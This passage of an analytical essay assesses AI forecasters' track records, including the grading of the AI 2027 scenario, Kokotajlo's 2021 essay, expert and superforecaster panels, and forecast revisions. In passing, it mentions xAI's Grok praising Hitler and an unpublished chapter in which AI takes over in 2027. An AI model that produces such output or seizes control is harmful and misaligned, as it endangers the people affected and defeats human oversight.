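The forecast date for superintelligence therefore moves by 17 months without any change in the evidence. The forecasters also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they adjusted the headline figure to a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

New evidence also changed the grade. In July they added a note that put the overall pace at about 75%. This matches the singly counted mean from February, but it is a separate estimate. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%.

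Individual measures were much less stable. The scenario had a leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that valuation in October, and the February grading put valuations at 44% of the predicted pace. A few months later, Lifland commented on the blog Second Thoughts that valuations were about on trend. The grade for coding time horizons depends on which curve represents the forecast. METR's measurements advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the team's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had mistakenly published. The first comparison tests the model better, but most readers saw the published curve.

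The forecast scored lowest on how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives the whole plot. Second Thoughts called this the most important part of the forecast and reported that actual progress was just 17% of what was predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the number was low mostly because they had misjudged the starting point. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, they had published *AI 2027* before seeing a METR study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. They later decided that the speed-up had grown during 2025, but from a lower level than they had assumed, so that by the end of the year it was about as large as they had originally thought it was at the beginning.

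Their replies disagreed about what the 17% meant. Kokotajlo warned readers not to conclude that progress was only 17% as fast as expected. Lifland wrote that progress was 17% slower than predicted, which would be 83% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts added corrections, but readers still had to rely on the forecasters to interpret their own score.

Grading the story's qualitative predictions requires more judgement. Lifland and Kokotajlo found most of them on pace, but admitted some misses. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now estimated a lead of two months at most. They had also predicted that no AI in ordinary use would misbehave in 2025 as badly as some had in 2023 and 2024. They were unsure whether the "MechaHitler" episode, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, counted as a counterexample, because users had partly prompted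 it. A stricter grader might have marked that prediction wrong. They gave themselves little credit for a long description of how companies train models, since it was already true when they published it.

Self-grading leaves these choices to people whose reputations are at stake, although Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet so that anyone could regrade the predictions. Outside graders haven't always been harsher. In *Checking in on AI-2027*, posted in autumn 2025, a forum reader judged reality to be roughly one month behind the scenario's schedule. After six months, that is a pace of about 83%, well above the self-graded figure from February.

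Even if every prediction for 2025 came true, that would only weakly support the forecast for 2027. Many people who doubt that AI will transform everything within a few years also expected better chatbots, higher revenue and more data centres in 2025, so those results don't favour either view. A commenter on Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* is two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress and one of a sudden leap, and that success with the first doesn't imply the second. Lifland expects some evidence to separate the two views before the leap, but agrees that it may not be obvious.

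### The record of "What 2026 Looks Like"

*AI 2027* had an attentive audience from the start partly because of Kokotajlo's earlier essay, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which described each year from 2022 to 2026. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then immediately corrected himself and listed three mistakes. Kokotajlo had predicted that American restrictions on chip exports would come in 2024 and that AI would first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also predicted a flood of AI propaganda, which never appeared.

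Kokotajlo went through a longer list of hits and misses with Collier in 2026. The table combines both accounts with the essay itself.

| Prediction | Year in the essay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that are fun but erratic | 2022 | ChatGPT came out that November |
| Revenue that repays training costs within about a year | 2023 | Collier counts this as correct |
| A contest between the US and China over chips | 2024 | Correct, but about two years early |
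| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | The shortage got worse |
| Enthusiasm for AI fades | 2024 | An outside grader put this among the worst misses |
| AI propaganda and separate internets for left and right | 2024–2026 | Kokotajlo thinks he was probably wrong, but is unsure how much propaganda there is |
| Models run for longer before answering | 2025 | Correct |
| Training on games such as Diplomacy produces AI agents | 2025 | Agents came, but from training on coding, maths and web research |
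| Useful AI assistants, which also play video games with people | 2026 | The assistants came, but the games mostly didn't |

The most systematic outside grading is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which covers 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its grader judged 19 completely right, nine ambiguous or partly right, and seven completely wrong. The post gives totals of eight for ambiguous or partly right and six for completely wrong, but its yearly figures add up to nine and seven. Accuracy was lower for later years, with seven of nine predictions completely right for 2022, five of ten for 2023, and seven of 16 for 2024.

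The grader spent about an hour on this, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Lifland, who was by then working with Kokotajlo. The scores are therefore useful outside evidence, but not fully independent. The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). Kokotajlo's completely wrong predictions were all among his bolder ones, with a difficulty of at least 3.

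Careful graders can still disagree about whether a forecast came true. Kokotajlo wrote that companies wouldn't train substantially bigger models in 2024. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* includes this among his most impressive predictions, but Collier judges that it didn't come true, because companies did train some bigger models. Kokotajlo's figure for the largest training run, about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, is much easier to judge than the word "substantially", and it exactly matched Epoch AI's central estimate in June 2024.

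*What 2026 looks like* has no Brier score because Kokotajlo didn't attach probabilities to its events, so any score depends on how confident the reader assumes he was. Leaving out the nine ambiguous predictions, he was right on 19 of 26. If he had given each of the 26 a 73% chance, his score would be 0.20. With 95% for each, it would be 0.245, barely better than answering 50% every time. The essay therefore scores badly if readers treat it as prophecy. Kokotajlo wrote in the essay that he fully expected reality to diverge from it quickly.

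His record is still impressive. In August 2021, when few people outside the field had talked to a chatbot, he described how models that predict text would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents. This is good evidence that he could foresee where the technology would go over a few years. It is weaker evidence that he could foresee social changes, since the grader's impression was that his technical claims were more accurate than his social ones.

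### Luck among many forecasters

People noticed the essay because it succeeded. If 100 authors each write a scenario, and each has a 2% chance of producing a strikingly good one by luck, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

There is also a 60% chance that two or more succeed. Afterwards, readers remember the successful authors and may never hear of the others.

This argument depends heavily on the number of authors. If only five people had written anything comparable, the chance of a lucky success would be just under 10%. Kokotajlo invited critics to produce a scenario of their own from 2021 that was as detailed as his and more accurate, and promised to "bow deeply in respect" if they could. He wrote his for a workshop where other people were also writing scenarios, but nobody seems to have counted the scenarios. One reader spent half an hour on a rival list of predictions,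 which correctly had AI passing the bar exam in 2023.

A success can be evidence of skill even when many successes come from luck. Suppose ten of the 100 authors are skilled and each have a 20% chance of writing a strikingly good scenario, while the other 90 each have a 2% chance. On average, 2 skilled authors and 1.8 unskilled ones will succeed. One success therefore raises the probability that an author is skilled from 10% to 53%. A second, independent success would raise it to 92%.

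The best test of forecasters is whether they do well repeatedly, because luck rarely lasts. In the 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, two of the top ten finishers in spring were also in the top ten partway through the summer round, according to Astral Codex Ten. If only luck mattered, about one would have repeated with 100 entrants, and usually none with several hundred. Skill probably played some part, but most of the leaders still changed within a season.

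Many of the 19 correct predictions in Kokotajlo's essay follow from one idea, that language models would keep improving and become products. Those predictions tended to succeed together, so the 19 don't count as separate trials. *AI 2027* is closer to a second trial, and it has scored respectably but not perfectly so far.

It also helps to ask whether an author was right for the right reasons. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had just worked out the obvious next steps for existing technology, but "kind of got lucky" with the exact years, which are the main point of a timeline forecast. His Diplomacy prediction supports this modest account, because he foresaw agents but not the kind of training that produced them.

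### Predictions that escape scoring

A forecaster can avoid a bad score by being vague. Kokotajlo wrote of 2022 that "The hype is building", which nobody could easily prove wrong. He also mentioned "Harris' election" in passing while describing 2024, which was wrong if it meant Kamala Harris would win but right if it meant only that she would be the candidate. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) limits this ambiguity in its grading of Aschenbrenner's essays by stating in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

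Kokotajlo left the boldest prediction in his story unpublished. He later explained that AI took over in 2027 in a draft chapter he had omitted. He suspected that many readers who expected AGI decades later had found the published part plausible without noticing that it was leading to a takeover. Because the chapter was omitted, the essay can be scored only on the years before the story became extraordinary.

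Other forecasts are only implied. Yudkowsky dismissed the premises of Cotra's report as clearly false and argued that she would have done better to say "I don't know". When pressed to say which way she was wrong, he answered that her dates were too late. One of her defenders replied that his bet about 2030 and his tweet suggesting that young children might not live to see kindergarten implied a median between 2028 and 2030. The defender argued that Cotra's forecast would turn out closer than Yudkowsky's if AI capable of destroying humanity arrived after 2037.

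Yudkowsky was entitled to reject a model without building another, as titotal did with *AI 2027*. But if he is wrong about the timing, his supporters can say he never gave a date, whereas Cotra's median of about 2050 is on record. People who publish explicit forecasts can reasonably complain that this punishes them for being clear. Graders could reduce the unfairness by comparing Cotra only with people who also published a date, and by giving no credit for accuracy to those who didn't.

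Publishing the numbers behind a forecast also lets readers trace its errors to particular assumptions. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading quoted a later review in which Alexander checked the parts of Cotra's model separately. Cotra had been close on how much companies would spend and on how much computing power a dollar would buy. Her largest error was about how quickly better methods would reduce the computing power that AI needs, where she had assumed progress of about 30% a year and Alexander put the real figure at 200%. Nobody can trace an error in Yudkowsky's dates this way, because he published no numbers behind them.

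## Whose AI forecasts have proved accurate

Nobody can fairly compare Yudkowsky's dates with Cotra's, because only Cotra published her numbers. Whole groups are also hard to compare. AI researchers, superforecasters, company heads and bloggers have rarely answered the same questions, so a group with a better record may just have faced easier ones.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a research review covering all subjects, lists surprisingly few studies that compare skilled forecasters with specialists. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. The review also corrects a popular claim that superforecasters beat American intelligence analysts by 30%. That figure compared the forecasters' best method of combining predictions with a prediction market among the analysts, so part of the gap came from the difference in methods.

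Since 2022, researchers have asked several groups the same questions about AI, and enough of those questions now have answers to roughly compare the groups' accuracy.

### An early comparison that went wrong

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the best-known early comparison of AI predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a collection of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and newer predictions were similar to ones that had already failed, which suggested that experts had no special insight into the date.

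In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the comparison between experts and non-experts came from a misread spreadsheet. The dataset had no column showing whether a person was an expert. Its "expert authority" column described how people had justified their predictions, for example by an expert's unexplained intuition. That label applied to 62 of the 95 predictions, exactly the number of experts in the published comparison, and Sotala agreed that the column had probably been misread. An AI researcher who gave a detailed argument could therefore have been counted as a non-expert. When AI Impacts classified people by profession instead, it did find differences, including the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers.

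Even without the error, the study would provide little evidence about who was accurate. Every forecast whose date had passed by 2012 had failed, but someone who predicted human-level AI for 2100 couldn't yet be proved wrong. Until AGI arrives, any test of this kind counts against people who predict early dates.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, because they also wanted to know whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds.

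Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. The institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and described the main results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome on four questions about AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
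|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave the four actual outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. These four results are little more evidence for the experts' view of AI than a single result would be, because all four followed largely from the rapid improvement of language models. If they were unrelated, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of that view.

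The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, but there they were less accurate. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from technology, and their AI forecasts were more accurate because AI happened to advance quickly.

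Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, with an average score that would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat extrapolating the trend.

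The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and how dangerous they thought AI and other threats would be by 2100. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

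### LEAP forecasts that AI has overtaken

LEAP, the same institute's longer-running panel, began in 2025, when the abilities of language models were already widely known. *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public as respondents to LEAP's second survey, held in August and September of that year. The institute doesn't seem to have published overall accuracy scores for each group, and most of the questions are still open. But AI has already passed some levels that most panellists didn't expect it to reach until the end of 2026 or later.

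One survey question covered LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The experts clearly underestimated the score, but the test was so small that it exaggerates AI's jump, which looks like five years of progress in a few weeks. A reader pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before.

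In April and May 2026 the panel forecast what METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate would be at the end of the year. The survey gave 1.5 hours as the current figure. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's median forecast.

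Benjamin Todd dates this achievement to April in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). If he is right, panellists may have been using an outdated starting figure to predict something that AI could already do. That would make their error more forgivable, but outdated figures are a common risk when companies test models before releasing them.

Superforecasters predicted slightly faster progress than experts on this question, and considerably faster progress toward an eight-hour horizon, which they expected in 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. On most earlier LEAP questions where superforecasters and experts disagreed, the experts had expected more progress. The superforecasters may have been learning from their mistakes. Among 264 people who answered a question about AI's eventual impact on society in both summer 2025 and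 spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters also raised their estimate about twice as much as experts did.

### People who expected AGI soon

Few panels are designed to test the forecasts of independent AI writers, but many people with a similar outlook answered the end-of-2024 survey that Epoch AI later analysed. The organisers recruited the 421 respondents mostly through X and a newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

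These respondents accurately forecast several AI test scores for the end of 2025. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, and AI reached 40.7%. On RE-Bench, the AI research tasks used in the *AI 2027* model, they expected 1.1 and AI reached 1.13. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62% against an actual 82%) and a computer-use test (60% against 72.6%). They were worse at predicting public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

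The newsletter's readers forecast FrontierMath scores much better than LEAP's panel did. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The readers had expected 40% by the end of 2025, and made their forecast with about eight months less information.

In the survey, respondents who expected machines to do every task by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The survey therefore doesn't show that people who expect AGI soon understand AI better. A forecaster can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think, as Ege Erdil does, that AI that does well on tests will take decades to automate most work.

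Cotra finished third of the 421 survey participants. But Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judged the date in her 2020 report to be about twenty years too late. His judgement is also a forecast, since AGI hasn't arrived. Cotra had already abandoned that date when she took the survey, so citing only the report or only the survey result gives an incomplete picture of her record.

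### The surprise in mathematics

The largest apparent error by AI researchers concerns mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 of them in December 2024. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000, and only one has a confirmed solution so far, which a person found.

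In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. In October it claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems.

Todd says the Navier–Stokes result has not yet been formally validated and expects that validation could take several years. The Clay Institute will consider a prize only after a solution has appeared in a suitable publication, withstood at least two years of scrutiny and won general acceptance, so it cannot officially confirm the result before late 2028. OpenAI released computer-checkable proofs for many of the other results but acknowledged that the rest could contain errors.

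Independent testing gives some reason to expect errors in OpenAI's results. In First Proof, a team of leading mathematicians gave AI models ten research-level problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best model got six or seven basically right. That model and those problems were different, so we can't infer how many of OpenAI's results are wrong. But the test does show that AI could already do some research mathematics, as judged by people outside the companies.

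The researchers' forecast could prove wrong even if the Navier–Stokes proof fails. Their question gave the Millennium problems only as examples, so solving another sufficiently famous problem would count, and OpenAI has claimed hundreds of candidate solutions. If one of them holds up and is important enough, AI will have reached the milestone about 28 years before the researchers' median, although that median doesn't mean they had ruled out 2026.

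LEAP's experts came closer, but they answered an easier question, which was whether AI would solve *or substantially assist* in solving a Millennium problem. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the result. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

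### Todd's comparison

Todd's article, published on 24 October 2026, compares forecasts from the previous 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The table collects forecasts from his article, LEAP and the end-of-2024 survey.

| Question | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
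|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Median survey respondent | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | Median LEAP expert | 14% | At least 33% |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Median LEAP expert | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Same | Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours | Same |
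| Same | Median member of the public | 3 hours | Same |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most LEAP forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

All of these forecasts were too low or seem likely to be. They give good support to Todd's claim that most people underestimated AI's revenue and its progress on tests, but less to his exact ranking of the groups. Most rows have only one group's forecast, and on the time horizon, which all three groups forecast, the superforecasters were slightly closer than the experts.

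Todd thinks he made two mistakes in his forecasts, which other people may also have made. He was unsure whether the faster AI progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected test scores to rise too evenly. When AI improves at a steady rate, a score that rose from 2% to 4% may later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, rather than from 10% to 12%.

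#### Company leaders

Todd suggests correcting company leaders' forecasts by assuming that anything they expect in six months will take six to 18 months. He thinks this would have worked fairly well, but taking up to three times as long as forecast is a substantial delay. It also isn't obvious how to apply the rule to longer forecasts. AGI "within five years" would mean within six years if leaders' forecasts tend to slip by up to a year, but within 15 if events tend to take up to three times as long as they forecast.

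The leaders have had some clear failures. AI Forecast Ledger counts as misses Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. But a collection of highly publicized predictions can't show how accurate company leaders usually are, and Schmidt's mathematics forecast may be an unusually successful example. Nobody has asked these leaders a fixed set of questions, as LEAP does with its panel, so they are the hardest group to compare with the rest.

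#### *AI 2027* and Todd himself

Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts because events have moved at 70–90% of its pace. That range comes from the scenario's own authors, and Todd didn't grade it again himself. By comparison, he predicted in 2025 that AI would reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it reached 94% in about 13 months, so progress on that test was almost five times as fast as he had expected. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the *AI 2027* estimate averages many measures, some of which change much more steadily than a test score.

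Like Kokotajlo and Lifland, Todd grades his own forecasts. He judges that three of his formal forecasts fell within the ranges he gave and that two were much too slow. He is open about his errors, including the 7% he gave to a Millennium problem, but he chose which forecasts to discuss and how to interpret the informal ones.

Todd also has a stake in the conclusion. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, which has spent years encouraging people to work on the risks of AI, and in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Critics accused him of repeating company hype. An article showing that even he had been too cautious gives him a good answer to them, and he would have had less reason to write it if progress had stalled. But the test scores and revenue figures he cites don't depend on his motives, and readers can look them up.

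A bigger problem is that the tournament, LEAP and Todd's comparison all cover parts of the same period of unusually fast progress. Someone who always predicts fast progress will look skilful in such a period, however many of their forecasts are checked. To distinguish that habit from skill, graders need a period when progress slows, so that they can see which of the successful forecasters noticed the slowdown in time.

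#### Objections from the other side

Three critics think forecasters who expect fast progress get too much credit from forecasts like these. Naam cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI has handled much shorter tasks than *AI 2027* projected. He accepts that many of these forecasters have been "stunningly accurate" in other predictions, but thinks their tests favour tidy tasks with clear answers.

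In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania says the prediction that AI would improve very fast was clearly correct. He treats the prediction that it would transform the world separately, and sees little of the expected economic growth or job loss. Todd agrees that large effects on growth and employment haven't appeared, but says that he and most other forecasters hadn't expected them yet. They therefore disagree partly about which forecasts to count.

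Casey Mock gave the harshest verdict in early 2026, when he claimed that predictions from people who warn of AI catastrophe had been wrong "nearly without exception". Marcus quotes him with approval in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. The claim is false for predictions about test scores, but Mock's examples are mainly political. He argues that these forecasters failed to anticipate impulsive officials and petty rivalries, such as a dispute between Anthropic and the American defence secretary over military uses of AI. None of the group comparisons above tests political predictions.

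### Whether fame goes with accuracy

The best-known evidence on famous forecasters comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s to 2003, Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, their forecasts were little better than giving every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules such as extrapolating the recent trend.

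The experts whom the media consulted most made worse forecasts than their less famous colleagues, largely because they were more overconfident. Tetlock thought this had to do with their style of thinking. People who explain everything with one big idea tell the simple, dramatic stories that journalists like. People who combine many ideas forecast better, but they keep adding qualifications, which makes them less interesting to interview.

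The same preference probably affects which AI forecasters become famous. A scenario with a year in its title is easier to report than a distribution that runs past 2050. But Tetlock's finding may not apply to which AI forecasts prove accurate. In his study, forecasters who made dramatic predictions usually expected a break with the trend, such as the collapse of a government, and the trend usually continued. The trend in AI is itself dramatic, so forecasters who extrapolate it can sound extreme, and those who sound sober are often predicting a break.

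Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's time horizons in early 2026 and predicted that growth would probably level off. The next AI model did better than their curve predicted. Alexander chose this case to make a point, and he has an interest in it as a co-author of *AI 2027*, but it does show that the cautious forecast can be the one that requires the trend to change.

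Tetlock could score each expert on many unrelated questions, but famous AI forecasters have made few predictions that anyone can score, and most of those concern the same trend. Nobody seems to have repeated his comparison for AI, so we don't know whether the best-known forecasters are more or less accurate than the rest.

Cendri Hutcherson and colleagues (2023) studied how accurate experts are and what the public expects from them. *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments of Societal Change* examines 719 predictions that psychologists made in the media early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Many of these predictions were outside the psychologists' own areas and rested on intuition or analogy.

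The researchers also asked 717 behavioural and social scientists and 394 other Americans in spring 2020 whether various social and psychological trends would go up or down. They compared the answers with data from six months and a year later. The scientists did about as well as chance and no better than the public, even on subjects where they considered themselves experts. In a separate study, people nevertheless expected psychologists to predict social change more accurately than most other scientists, politicians or laypeople could.

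This is good evidence that the public sometimes trusts a group's forecasts far more than its accuracy justifies. It applies best to forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and society, because the AI researchers who make them are often outside their field too. It applies less well to forecasts of AI's test scores, where forecasters can extrapolate from years of measurements and where AI experts did beat the public.

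Geoffrey Hinton knew a great deal about neural networks, but he misjudged hospitals when he made his prediction about radiologists. In a June 2026 interview, which Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes, he called the prediction "way early" and explained that he hadn't known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on one former student, who didn't particularly like people and spent his days interpreting scans. He had also not foreseen that cheaper scans would lead hospitals to do more of them.

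In 2025 Nate Silver, known for forecasting elections, predicted that AI would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while Tyler Cowen, an economist and blogger, expected it in one or two. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger used this disagreement in *How well can large language models predict the future?* to introduce new results from ForecastBench, which scores AI on predicting real events. The trend in those results suggested parity in late 2026, closer to Cowen's forecast.

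In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) disputes the comparison because the superforecasters answered a different set of questions in 2024, under severe time pressure, and AI developers have since learned where the questions come from. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable.

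Other contests put people and AI on the same questions. Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, with other AIs second and fifth. In another Metaculus contest that summer, a team of ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AIs, but the margin was not statistically significant. People took the top four individual places, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

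The best people may therefore still be ahead, but by so little that Silver's forecast of 10 to 15 years looks much too long and Cowen's of one or two looks about right. Both men were famous when they made their predictions, but only Silver was famous for forecasting.

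## What happens to an author's standing when forecasts change or fail

Nobody seems to have checked whether Nate Silver's readers trust him less now that his forecast looks too cautious. Kokotajlo and Lifland are easier to study because they have published new dates every few months since *AI 2027* and kept a record of the old ones. Their dates moved later during 2025 and much earlier during 2026. A reader could take these changes as honest learning or as a sign that they never knew what date to predict.

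### Nineteen months of revisions

The team has also changed which milestone it discusses most, so each row of the table lists the milestone. "AGI" here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates up to January 2026 come from a history that the AI Futures Project published that month, and the rest come from its later updates.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons given |
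|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Starting point |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with personal adjustments |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Same forecast, nearer milestone |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; an impressive new AI model |
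| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Better modelling, including two new methods |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 | Same forecast, later milestone |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

The forecasters' dates moved later in 2025 partly because they revised their own work. In July, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 after corrections to the timeline model and METR's finding that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. In November, he moved it to 2035 because the replacement model gave later dates.

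The next change was a response to news about AI. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, METR had revised its tests, the newest models had kept up the fast trend, and the forecasters now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, not every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The forecasters' median dates for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier.

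In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their dates had moved only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident. They had added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that both agreed with the method based on time horizons. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the team admitted it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views.

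The August post also changed what the dates mean. The team had never settled whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its documentation implied that they did, but some members had assumed they didn't. Since August, all its forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This change alone would make the date earlier for any member who had been allowing for a slowdown.

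The largest change came in November, when Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to his post, which Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi. The shift took less than three months.

### When changing a forecast is a mistake

Forecasters should change their forecasts when they learn something relevant, but they shouldn't be able to predict which way their probabilities will move on average. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. She is waiting for the result of an important test, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a result that would raise her probability to 50%. If she doesn't get that result, her probability must fall to 10%, because

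0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%

If she planned to stay at 20% after a disappointing result, her expected future probability would be 27.5%, so she would have no reason to say 20% today.

A forecaster can reason perfectly and still have a one in four chance of more than doubling her probability next month, so a big revision is not a fault in itself. Her critics should worry more if no result could lower her probability.

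The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2030, not to the median date. Someone who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, will always have a median in the seventh year ahead. Each year without AGI moves that median a year later, even though the forecaster has made no error. But Kokotajlo's AGI median moved by more than two years between April 2025 and January 2026, far too much for this effect to explain.

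Swings back and forth can show that a forecaster overreacts to news. Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and 27% in early 2026. Since November his probability has presumably been above 50% again. A coherent forecaster at 27% has at most a 54% chance of ever returning to 50%, since a higher chance would push the expected future probability above 27%. By the same reasoning, a forecaster at 50% has at most a 68% chance of ever falling to 27%. Up to 37% of coherent forecasters could therefore make the round trip, so one round trip is weak evidence of overreaction. Three round trips would be strong evidence, because at most 5% of coherent forecasters would make that many.

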